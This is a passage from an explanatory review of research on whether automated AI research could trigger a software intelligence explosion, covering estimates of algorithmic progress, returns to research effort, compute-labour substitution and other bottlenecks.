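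Extrapolating the results to about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the compute of a notable 2023 model, gives a total efficiency gain of 3,360x over an LSTM. The switch to transformers accounts for 352x, the Chinchilla rule for 3.7x, and everything else for about 2.6x. That 2.6x includes a twofold saving, taken from earlier studies, for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word. The transformer and Chinchilla gains, which both depend on scale, make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 FLOP, the gain from 2012 to 2023 was only about 20x, less than the 32x that Moore's law would give in ten years.

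The total of 3,360x works out at 2.1x a year, but researchers did not make a new 2.1x discovery every year. They invented the transformer once, and its advantage over the LSTM grew as training runs got larger. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same methods. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2x. A software loop on fixed training compute could not be expected to produce the gains that come from scaling up.

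The exact numbers are unreliable. Epoch AI pointed out that an earlier version of the results extrapolated across five orders of magnitude of compute. Even with the curves held to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP, a 25% smaller difference between the two scaling slopes would reduce the total to 485x, and a 25% larger one would raise it to 35,860x. Researchers have also put far more effort into learning how to scale transformers than LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. The finding that the gap widens with scale is more certain than any estimate of its size in 2023.

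The experiments also leave out much recent work. A forum comment, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists methods in DeepSeek and Kimi models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, including compressed attention memory, finer-grained mixtures of experts and a newer optimiser. Other inventions save something other than training compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of changes to attention that let transformers handle long documents without running out of memory. Such an invention may be essential to a useful product but save very few training FLOP.

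### Better algorithms or better data?

Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that researchers credit algorithms with gains that mostly came from data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up as Llama 2 but performs much better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, while Qwen3 was trained on more data, including large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble benchmark tests. Millidge also cites the revenues of Scale AI and Surge AI, which hire people to write and label training examples. Each company took in around $1 billion, and as far as he could tell, most of it came from large AI companies.

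He presents this as a judgement from experience, without detailed evidence, and makes exceptions for reinforcement learning and some recent changes to architecture. He also proposes testing it by holding compute fixed, training old and new model designs on old and new datasets, and seeing which change matters more.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared the gains from better data with those from better model recipes. They took one public model recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained the combinations with up to 10^19 FLOP. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets ran from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, which is selected by a trained filter from a much larger web crawl. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, the newest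 data gave a 12-fold compute saving and the newest model recipe gave a 3.7-fold saving.

Changing both together improved efficiency by only 1.57x a year, or about 15-fold over the six years. Multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give 44-fold. As with the components Gundlach and colleagues tested, treating the separate savings as independent overstates the combined gain.

This is the best direct support for Millidge's claim, but it may not carry over to the largest models. A small model has little capacity, so it benefits a lot from careful data selection. A large model can absorb more mediocre text, and if the filter is too strict, it must be trained on the same pages many times. Patel and Han also think their measure undervalues the model recipes, because many of the changes between 2019 and 2025 were meant to make very large training runs stable or affordable. However,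 their results may understate the gains from data, because they did not test synthetic data or examples written by experts, which are central to Millidge's argument.

How well a dataset scores also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse on these benchmarks than models trained on the older OpenWebText, but they might have done better on a test of programming.

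Gundlach and colleagues seem to contradict the data claim, since they attribute most of the historical gain to a change of architecture. However, they measured every model's loss on the same kind of text, which can't detect the benefit of training on better data. *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, another forum comment, similarly argues that better data is especially likely to improve performance on practical tasks. The two studies also cover different periods. Gundlach and colleagues start in 2012 and include the arrival of the transformer, while the oldest recipe in Patel and Han's study already uses one. Quite possibly, architecture contributed most up to 2017 and data afterwards.

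Evidence from larger training runs is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison at 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although its creators claimed a tenfold gain for their own new dataset. Distillation does not seem to explain the fast estimates either. Ho and colleagues' sixfold estimate excludes models they knew to be distilled, and including those models lowers it to about fivefold, though companies do not always disclose distillation. In support of a larger role for data, Epoch AI observes that capabilities recently improved for a year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than algorithmic improvements that depend on scale.

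If data is the main source, S is still growing, but through a different kind of research. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han quote on this point, notes that automated researchers could do much of this research by trial and error, training models on different datasets and keeping whatever works best. But there is a limit to the gains from selecting more carefully from the same web pages, and further gains would have to come from new or synthetic data.

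## How much does extra research effort improve AI software?

Whether the software loop speeds up or fades out depends largely on r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of research effort. Nobody can yet measure r for automated research, so researchers estimate it from years in which people did the work and assume it would be similar once AI took over.

### From two growth rates to an estimate

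When software and research effort both grow at constant rates, the estimate is a simple division:

r = growth rate of S / growth rate of E

The growth rates have to be logarithmic, so a tripling counts as ln 3, or 1.10, and a doubling as ln 2, or 0.69. If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, r is 1.10 / 1.10 = 1, which is the threshold. r would be about 1.6 if efficiency tripled each year while effort doubled (1.10 / 0.69), or if efficiency grew sixfold while effort tripled.

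Differences of this size are well within the uncertainty about how fast software improves. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2025 that it improves 6x a year, with a range from 1x to 50x. If effort triples each year, that range allows any r from 0 to 3.6.

Dividing one growth rate by the other can also go wrong when both rates are accurate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this method on the open-source chess program Stockfish, using 255 measurements of its playing strength between 2013 and 2024. They measured research effort by the number of tests per day on the platform where Stockfish's developers try out changes. They converted playing strength into efficiency using the known benefit of faster hardware, where doubling the speed adds about 99 points of chess rating.

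Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and the number of tests by 23%, and dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4. When Erdil and colleagues fitted the full growth equation to the data, they got a λ of 0.39, a β of 0.48 and an r of only 0.83. The results differ because the division assumes that 23% more testing each year could sustain 55% growth indefinitely. In the fitted equation, Stockfish was growing faster than its long-run pace of about 19% a year, and with such a low β, a period of fast growth takes years to fade.

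Chess programs are the best-measured case in AI-related software, and the central estimate of r is below the threshold of 1. However, the standard error is 0.15, so the data don't rule out that value. Chess programs are also very different from language models.

### Estimates from other fields

For four other fields, Erdil and colleagues had only average doubling times for efficiency, which ranged from nine months in computer vision to more than six years in linear programming, a mathematical method for problems such as scheduling. They measured effort by counting the authors who published in each field. The highest estimate, 3.5, is for SAT solvers, programs that check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once. It depends on a doubling time of two years, which they inferred from another paper's statement that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

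Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied a similar method for Epoch AI in 2025, measuring effort by the number of published papers and adding language models. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Chan and colleagues calculate that if r stayed at these levels after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

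Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, measures research effort by staff numbers at AI companies, which have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Most other estimates measure efficiency by the compute needed to train a model. Tadepalli uses the compute needed to run one, which determines how many AI researchers fit on a fixed stock of chips. Based on the prices of openly available models, and after allowing for better hardware, Tadepalli estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score on a graduate-level science test fell 3.2-fold a year. Pooling this with three training-based estimates lowers the rate to 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

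| Field | Source | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | Erdil and colleagues | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Linear programming | Erdil and colleagues | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| SAT solvers | Erdil and colleagues | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | Erdil and colleagues | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Computer vision | Erdil and colleagues | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Computer vision | Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
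| Language models | Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Language models, mainly the cost of running them | Tadepalli | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

The ranges for chess and Tadepalli's estimate are 95% intervals, and the others are 90%. Most central estimates are above 1, but only two of the eight ranges exclude values below 1, and one of those is for SAT solvers.

### Eth and Davidson's case for a higher r

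Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson make the best-known argument that software could overcome diminishing returns in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They accept that each improvement is harder to find than the last, but argue that r may well be above 1.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson start from Erdil and colleagues' figures and consider computer vision the most relevant area. They add a very rough estimate of 4 for algorithms in general, which they get by dividing a median efficiency gain of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

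Eth and Davidson then make two upward adjustments to their estimate of r. Better post-training and methods that let models run faster multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might raise r by up to a factor of two. Most estimates count only gains from doing the same things with less computing, so including new capabilities might double r again. To measure capabilities on the same scale, they count an improvement as a doubling of software if it adds as much to AI's cognitive output as a doubling of efficiency would. Their best guess after these adjustments is that r is about 1 to 4.

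The historical figures come from a period when computing power was growing quickly, so Eth and Davidson lower the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a fixed stock of chips. The threshold of 1 is the midpoint of that range in ratio terms. They still consider a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely", but all three adjustments are judgements, and a slightly different choice for any of them would move most of the range to one side of the threshold.

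The adjustment for capabilities also assumes that better researchers are interchangeable with more researchers. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does on them per unit of compute. Both have to improve fast enough for an explosion, and a surplus of one can't make up for a shortage of the other.

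In Tadepalli's calculation, the return to research effort is 3.45 for the share of tasks AI can do and 1.07 for efficiency, so efficiency is more likely to be the constraint. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of simulated combinations of the inputs, but Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability. If this model is right, Eth and Davidson can't raise r simply because AI is learning to do new tasks. Part of their adjustment would still hold, because Tadepalli counts better work on an existing task as a gain in efficiency.

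### Do the estimates measure research effort?

Counts of papers or staff miss much of the relevant work. For example, Ho and Whitfill note that language models rely on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a neural network. The idea came largely from computer vision, so a count of language papers leaves out the research behind it. Similarly, counting OpenAI's staff leaves out academic research that the company draws on.

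Ho and Whitfill think that correcting for this might well raise r, because academic research has probably grown more slowly than AI companies. The effect could be large. If software improves threefold a year, r is 1.3 when calculated from 2.3-fold growth in company staff, but 2.7 if the whole community whose ideas matter grows only 1.5-fold. Changes in the average quality of researchers could also bias the result. If newcomers are less able than existing researchers, headcount overstates the growth of effort and the estimate of r is again too low.

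It is also hard to show statistically that measured effort drives progress at all. Erdil and colleagues re-examined the American productivity data that Bloom and colleagues had used to calculate a β of 3.1. Productivity and research effort had both risen so steadily that 67 years of data were only about as useful as three for telling λ and β apart. Erdil and colleagues could not even rule out that research effort had no effect. Data from Stockfish gave clearer evidence of an effect, but its developers may have run more tests when the project looked promising, and Erdil and colleagues found no way to separate cause from effect.

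Chan and colleagues instead use a thought experiment to argue that AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many researchers as today, or if they worked a tenth as fast. This is a convincing reason to think effort matters, but we can't use it to determine whether r is 0.7 or 1.5.

### Does computing power deserve the credit?

Growth in compute may explain part of the progress that these estimates attribute to researchers. Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate for language models that includes both compute and researchers. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year. They give compute a weight of about two thirds, which is their guess at its share of research spending.

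If labour gets the remaining third of the weight, total research effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Software improved about threefold a year on the measure used, so r is just under 1. Counting only staff as research effort would have given an r of about 1.3.

If the stock of chips is fixed, r falls again, because a growing AI workforce would increase only the labour part of research effort. Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of one third and so divide r by three, which puts all their estimates below 1, including the 1.9 for language models. The size of this reduction depends on how easily labour can replace experimental compute. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that it ranges from zero to a reduction that no value of r could overcome unless ideas became easier to find.

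Eth and Davidson reply that with better algorithms, experiments also need less compute. If a laptop could train a model the size of GPT-3, any researcher could run experiments at that scale. Researchers can also learn about large models from small ones, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs with less than a thousandth of the compute. These are good reasons to doubt that progress would stop, but they don't establish how much it would slow down. Eth and Davidson halve their estimate. With Ho and Whitfill's reduction, Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 would become 0.3 to 1.3.

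### Few data points, and a value that may fall

There is less independent evidence than the number of estimates suggests. Ho worked on both computer vision estimates in the table, and Eth and Davidson rely on the earlier one. Erdil and colleagues argue that even one observation can be informative. Their 90% range for r was 0.03 to 37.5 before they used the vision data and 0.82 to 2.42 afterwards. But the narrower range is valid only if the growth equation is correct, and they point out that nobody can test the equation on a single observation.

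Even an accurate estimate of r for the past might not apply after automation, because researchers will already have found the easiest ideas. Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed set of chips can support only so much intelligence, but they see no reason for that limit to be just above human ability. Being the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science doesn't make humans the most intelligent possible. The first AI systems able to automate AI research will also probably need far more computing to train than a person's brain uses from birth to adulthood, so there should be a lot of room for more efficient learning. If automation arrives sooner, people will have used up fewer ideas by then.

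This argument is about how far away the limit is, but the speed of an explosion also depends on how quickly r falls along the way. Eth and Davidson themselves say it might fall quickly, because larger computers kept letting researchers look for good algorithms at scales nobody had tried. A fixed stock of chips would end that supply of easy discoveries. This worry is more serious because Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale.

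Ho and Whitfill also doubt whether the equation should be used at all. Jones wrote it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few per cent a year, but automation could multiply research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes, when even an infinite number of top researchers would have to wait for their experiments to finish. The economist Phil Trammell has proposed an equation that limits how much extra effort can achieve at a given level of software, but its parameters are harder to estimate. Accounting for AI researchers becoming more intelligent as well as more numerous might raise r, or lower it if intelligence has grown more slowly than effective compute.

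### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing records, and that experiments would now be more useful. They would like to measure how much of software progress comes from data by controlling which algorithms and training data each model uses. A large role for data might make an explosion less likely, for example if the best data has to come from human experts. Patel and Han's comparison of old and new datasets was a small experiment of this kind, but it did not include expert-written or synthetic data, so it does not show how much of the work AI could take over.

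Another proposal is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover. This would separate the effect of compute from that of labour, which is hard to do with historical data because the two grew together. If progress is proportional to research effort and compute has the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill assume, a team with twice the compute should make about 59% more progress. If it made only 10% more, researchers would account for most past gains, and a fixed stock of chips would limit progress much less.

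Scaling experiments would test whether algorithms that work well in small training runs also work in large ones. If they usually do, AI researchers could make many discoveries with small experiments. If many of the best small-scale ideas fail at larger scales, researchers would need large runs to find out which to keep. Only a few companies can afford to run this test at the scale of the largest models.

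Better records would also help. Chan and colleagues want AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems as researchers. Those figures would replace Ho and Whitfill's guess about the share that goes to compute. In Tadepalli's simulations, which don't include any shortage of compute for experiments, knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

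An experiment lasting a few months could measure what additional researchers or chips contribute at today's level of software. It would reveal much less about β, because estimating β requires observing the same kind of research get harder over many doublings.

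## Would a fixed supply of computing power stop the software loop?

The software loop supplies more and better researchers, but no more chips. This is a serious problem if AI research depends mainly on trial and error. Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea for a better training method will work, so they have to test it by training a model. With a fixed stock of chips, a million AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting to run their tests.

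Someone who expects an explosion could reply that AI researchers would learn to get the most out of each experiment, and that progress would then continue at a high, steady pace. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, gives the sceptic's answer, which is that ideas get harder to find, so each improvement takes more experiments than the last. Once experiments are as efficient as they can be, progress on the same chips has to slow down.

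### Where the research compute goes

AI companies spend heavily on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that only a tenth of OpenAI's 2024 research compute, about $500 million out of $5 billion, went into final training runs. The rest went to scaling experiments, basic research, synthetic data and other work. To get this split, Epoch AI compared reports of OpenAI's total compute bill with its own estimates of what it cost to train the models released between April 2024 and March 2025. OpenAI owned few chips at the time, so its cloud bill covers almost all of its compute. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, according to Epoch AI.

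The remaining 90% is an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on experiments, since it includes spending on synthetic data. This share also doesn't show that experiments are irreplaceable. A company buys experiments as long as they are worth their price, and in 2024 OpenAI could not have hired a thousand times as many researchers instead. For the software loop, we need to know how much research a company could do if labour became abundant while compute stayed scarce.

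### How well can labour replace compute?

Economists often answer questions like this with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). For AI research it reads:

E = [a × K^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

E is research effort, as in Jones's equation. K is experimental compute, L is research labour (human or AI), and a is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and beyond some point extra labour adds almost nothing. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a × L^(1−a).

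The table shows how research effort changes when labour grows and compute stays fixed. Effort starts at 1, and both inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Effort with a million times the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | 250,000 | None |
| 1 | 32 | 1,000 | None |
| 0.83 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
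| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If λ is 1, these figures also show how many times faster software improves, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. They depend on the weights as well as on σ. Ho and Whitfill guessed that compute has a weight of two thirds. With that weight, a thousandfold rise in labour at σ = 1 increases effort only tenfold, and the limit at σ = 0.83 falls from 32 to 7.6.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu work out when the software loop can sustain itself under this formula. If σ is above 1, labour eventually accounts for nearly all research effort, so the usual condition applies and r must exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by the weight of labour must exceed 1, so with equal weights r must exceed 2. If σ is below 1, research effort approaches a ceiling while ideas keep getting harder to find, and no value of r is high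 enough. The only exception is a negative β, which would mean that each improvement made the next one easier to find. But then a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

A value of σ slightly below 1 would still allow a large speed-up. At σ = 0.83, a thousandfold rise in labour makes research ten times as fast. But the next doubling of labour adds only 14% to that speed. At that point, progress would keep accelerating only if r were above 5, so the likely result is a jump in speed followed by a slowdown.

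### Estimates from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu were also the first to estimate σ for leading AI companies. Their 27 observations, each for one company in one year, cover DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016 to 2024, Anthropic from 2022 to 2024 and DeepSeek from 2023 to 2024.

The method relies on prices. Over this period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. A company that wants to keep its costs down will respond by using more compute per researcher, and how much more depends on σ, which measures how easily compute can replace labour. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, compute per researcher should rise by σ%.

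In the simplest version of the model, σ is 2.58, so labour and compute are strong substitutes. With that value and equal weights on the two, a thousandfold rise in labour would increase research effort about 330-fold on the same chips.

The other version replaces compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. Whitfill and Wu measure this by dividing research compute by training compute. They reason that a test on a small model may reveal little about a model thousands of times larger, so experiments have to grow with the frontier. Better algorithms don't increase the number of these experiments, because they raise the effective compute for experiments and for the frontier model by the same factor. The estimated σ is −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from 0. If σ is 0, extra researchers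 are useless without extra experiments.

Both results come from the shrinking share of the companies' spending that went to wages. In the first version, companies spent a growing share on compute even as it got cheaper, so they must have been buying a lot of it in place of labour. In the second, the price of the near-frontier experiments they were buying rose faster than wages because frontier models were growing so quickly. Companies still spent a growing share on these experiments, as they would if they could not replace them. We can't tell from spending records which description is right.

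Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods:

| Sample or method | σ between compute and labour | σ between near-frontier experiments and labour |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024, when AI may already have been helping | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only, which has the best wage data | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
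| Local wages used to isolate the effect of prices | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The paper describes its results as qualitatively similar throughout. But a different way of calculating compute prices lowers the first estimate to 0.89, which puts it below 1, the threshold that matters most. The standard error is about 0.10, so the true value could easily be slightly above or below 1.

The weakest part of the data is research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they used a report by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to every company and year. The ratio is very different from Epoch AI's, probably because the two sources separate research from training differently. An error in the ratio would not bias σ if the ratio stayed constant, but it seems to have changed since 2024. Epoch AI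 reports that OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, while the final training run for GPT-5 used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5.

A constant ratio undermines the second estimate the most. It implies that the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run never changed, so the data cannot show how companies respond when that number changes. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong.

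Whitfill and Wu offer one argument for each version. The first version has better data. However, if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not change the estimate of σ, but it changes the estimate completely. This test is less informative than it appears, because Whitfill and Wu calculated research compute from training compute, so the same number enters both sides of their equation. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues also describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They think the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that nobody knows whether they do.

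Giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human labour in such an experiment. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If labour and compute have equal weights, doubling the researchers should increase progress by 47% if σ is 2.58 and not at all if σ is 0, so good answers could rule out one of Whitfill and Wu's two results. But the increase would be 40% if σ is 0.83 and 41% if it is 1. No manager could tell these apart, even though a σ of 1 gives three times as much research effort as a σ of 0.83 when labour increases a thousandfold.

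### Davidson's case against a hard limit

Before anyone had estimated σ for AI companies, sceptics used estimates from other industries. Epoch AI cited 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. At about that value, unlimited researchers of unlimited ability could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. According to Forethought, economic estimates range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would mean a maximum speed-up of between 2 and 100 times. Davidson gives several reasons to expect a higher σ in AI research.

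Most importantly, researchers can change how they experiment. They could run smaller and more efficient experiments, as Eth and Davidson also proposed. They could also catch bugs before a run starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Factories have much less scope for this. A company that makes washing machines can tune its production line, but it has no close equivalent to running a much smaller experiment and extrapolating from the result.

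Sceptics can answer that software progress depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version, and that this number stays fixed. Davidson replies that the number must have fallen over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. If such experiments were essential, software progress should have slowed, but it did not. This is good evidence against a σ near 0 but weaker evidence against a value such as 0.7, because the number of researchers grew during the same period and could have made up for some of the shortage. The leading companies may also have kept up their own number of experiments by buying a larger share of the world's chips.

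The dispute therefore depends largely on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Chan and colleagues think further research could plausibly improve such predictions.

Better judgement would also help, because researchers would waste fewer experiments on ideas that fail. Economic estimates of σ measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AI researchers would also become more intelligent and think faster. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one. This is a large effect for a change within the human range, but eight guesses are weak evidence. Companies may also give their best researchers more compute, so part of those researchers' apparent advantage may come from compute rather than judgement.

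Davidson also doubts that the economic estimates apply to such a large change. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, while a software explosion could multiply research labour by thousands or more. Economists use the CES formula largely because it is convenient, and nobody has tested it over that range. This is a strong objection to any precise ceiling, but it doesn't by itself favour a higher σ, because labour might become a worse substitute for compute once researchers had used up the easy ways to economise on compute.

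Davidson argues that σ would be higher, since long-run estimates tend to exceed short-run ones. Charles Jones has suggested that firms struggle at first to use a sudden increase in labour, then invent production methods that suit it. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers could reorganise their work in days or weeks, while human firms take years. But the AI researchers might need experiments to find out which new research methods are effective, and compute would limit those experiments too.

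In the extreme case, enough researchers that are AIs could replace an experiment by doing all of a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. Davidson uses this example only to show that labour can replace compute in principle. It would not relieve a shortage of chips, because these researchers run on chips and would need far more computing than an ordinary program to do the same arithmetic.

Progress might also come from methods that need few large experiments, such as improving the instructions and tools around a finished model. Davidson argues that a compute limit would have to block every such route to prevent an explosion. But some routes may offer only limited gains. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel already runs at 50% of the maximum possible efficiency, research can at most double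 its speed.

Davidson's best guess is that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. He infers this range from the maximum speed-up he considers plausible. He finds a maximum below tenfold implausible and one below thirtyfold somewhat implausible, judgements that draw on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with abundant labour. He admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum.

If Davidson is right about σ, a shortage of compute would matter little early in an explosion and a lot later. He considers the difference between a σ of 0.83 and a σ of 1 small until AI has multiplied research labour by well over a thousand. That is generous, because the formula already gives a threefold difference in research effort at a thousand. He also says the returns to software research look "comfortably" high enough for an explosion if σ is 1. This is hard to reconcile with Forethought's own range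 for r of 0.5 to 2 on a fixed stock of chips, which extends well below the threshold.

After allowing for a shortage of compute, Davidson puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%. He defines the explosion as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective training compute in less than a year with no additional hardware.

### Algorithms that pay off only at scale

Compute could limit the software loop even if AI researchers needed no experiments. They might find excellent algorithms that work only in training runs larger than their chips allow. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale, which makes this a real possibility.

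The usual assumption is that software and training compute multiply each other. If we measure capability in units proportional to effective compute, this means C = S × T. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues compare it with an extreme alternative:

C = min(S, T) × T

The term min(S, T) is the smaller of S and T. Suppose that, in arbitrary units, T is 100 and S is 50, so C is 5,000. Doubling S to 100 doubles C to 10,000. Raising S further, even to a million, leaves C at 10,000, because there isn't enough compute to use the better algorithms. If the developer then doubles its training compute to 200, C quadruples to 40,000.

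In this model, automating AI research could produce a leap in software and then stop improving capability until more chips arrived. While S is above T, a 1% improvement in software adds nothing to capability, so the core loop has a strength of zero. A high σ would not change this, because σ affects how easily researchers find algorithms, not whether they can use them.

The model would also change how we interpret past progress. If S was already above T, the usual estimate of software, C divided by T, would equal T. A fourfold increase in compute would then look like a fourfold increase in software, even if nobody had discovered anything. Estimates of r based on such data would be too high for a fixed stock of chips.

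Real algorithms don't follow such a strict rule. Cunningham and colleagues summarise Gundlach and colleagues' results as showing that pretraining software improved about 1.5x a year at small scale and 2.5x at the frontier, so progress continued even at a fixed small scale. If the same research effort produced 1.5x a year on a fixed stock of chips instead of the 2.5x seen at the frontier, r would be less than half as high.

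Progress may also have favoured large scales because developers expected to have more compute every year and looked for algorithms that would make good use of it. Cunningham and colleagues ask why we don't already know of designs that would lead to superintelligence if we had enough chips to run them. They answer that researchers with limited compute have no incentive to look for such designs and no way to test them.

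Economists call this directed technical change. If it explains the pattern, AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would work on getting more out of training runs of the size their chips allowed, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The 1.5x rate would then be an unreliable estimate of what they could achieve, because it comes from a period when the best-funded researchers were working on ever larger models. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that rapid self-improvement may still be feasible under this limit, but only if research changes direction in this way. Researchers would have an incentive to make this change, but good algorithms for a fixed scale may not exist.

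## What else could slow automated AI research?

More chips would not remove every limit on automated research. Some tasks may still need people, some steps have to wait for earlier ones, a large training run takes months, and good data may run short.

### Tasks that still need people

Suppose a research project takes a team 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work instantly. The other ten days of work remain, so the team finishes ten times sooner. It can't do any better until AI takes over more of the work. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, to scientific research in this way:

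speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/m)

Here f is the share of the work that AI does, and m is how many times faster AI does it. When f is 0.9, the whole project goes 5.3 times as fast if m is 10, 9.2 times as fast if m is 100, and 10 times as fast if m is infinite.

This cap assumes that the remaining work is indispensable. But a team with too few people to judge which ideas are promising might simply test more ideas. Tadepalli allows for this with a more general formula for the most research effort that a fixed human staff can support, as a multiple of what it could do alone:

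ceiling = 1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily more of one research task makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, tasks can't replace one another, and the ceiling is the same as in Amdahl's law. The table compares σ = 0 with σ = 0.61, the value in Tadepalli's calibration.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Ceiling at σ = 0 | Ceiling at σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 6 |
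| 90% | 10 | About 370 |
| 99% | 100 | About 130,000 |

Research effort would reach these ceilings only with unlimited AI labour. If AI labour is equivalent to a thousand times the human staff and σ is 0.61, research effort rises about 210-fold when AI can do 90% of tasks and about 960-fold when it can do 99%. In the 99% case, the main constraint is the amount of AI labour rather than the number of people.

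The cap also assumes that the automated share stays at 90%. In Tadepalli's model, AI never takes over every task, but an explosion is still possible if the share that needs people shrinks fast enough. For that to happen, the cap has to more than double each time cumulative research effort doubles. One doubling of effort must then cut the human share from 10% to below 5% if tasks can't replace one another, or to below 7.6% if they partly can (σ = 0.61).

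Tadepalli estimates how fast the human share is shrinking by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with the distribution of how long research tasks take people. This calculation produced the return of 3.45 mentioned earlier (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). It uses a task's length to measure its difficulty for AI, which could be misleading. Deciding which research direction to drop might take an experienced scientist ten minutes and still be beyond an AI system that can write software for a week.

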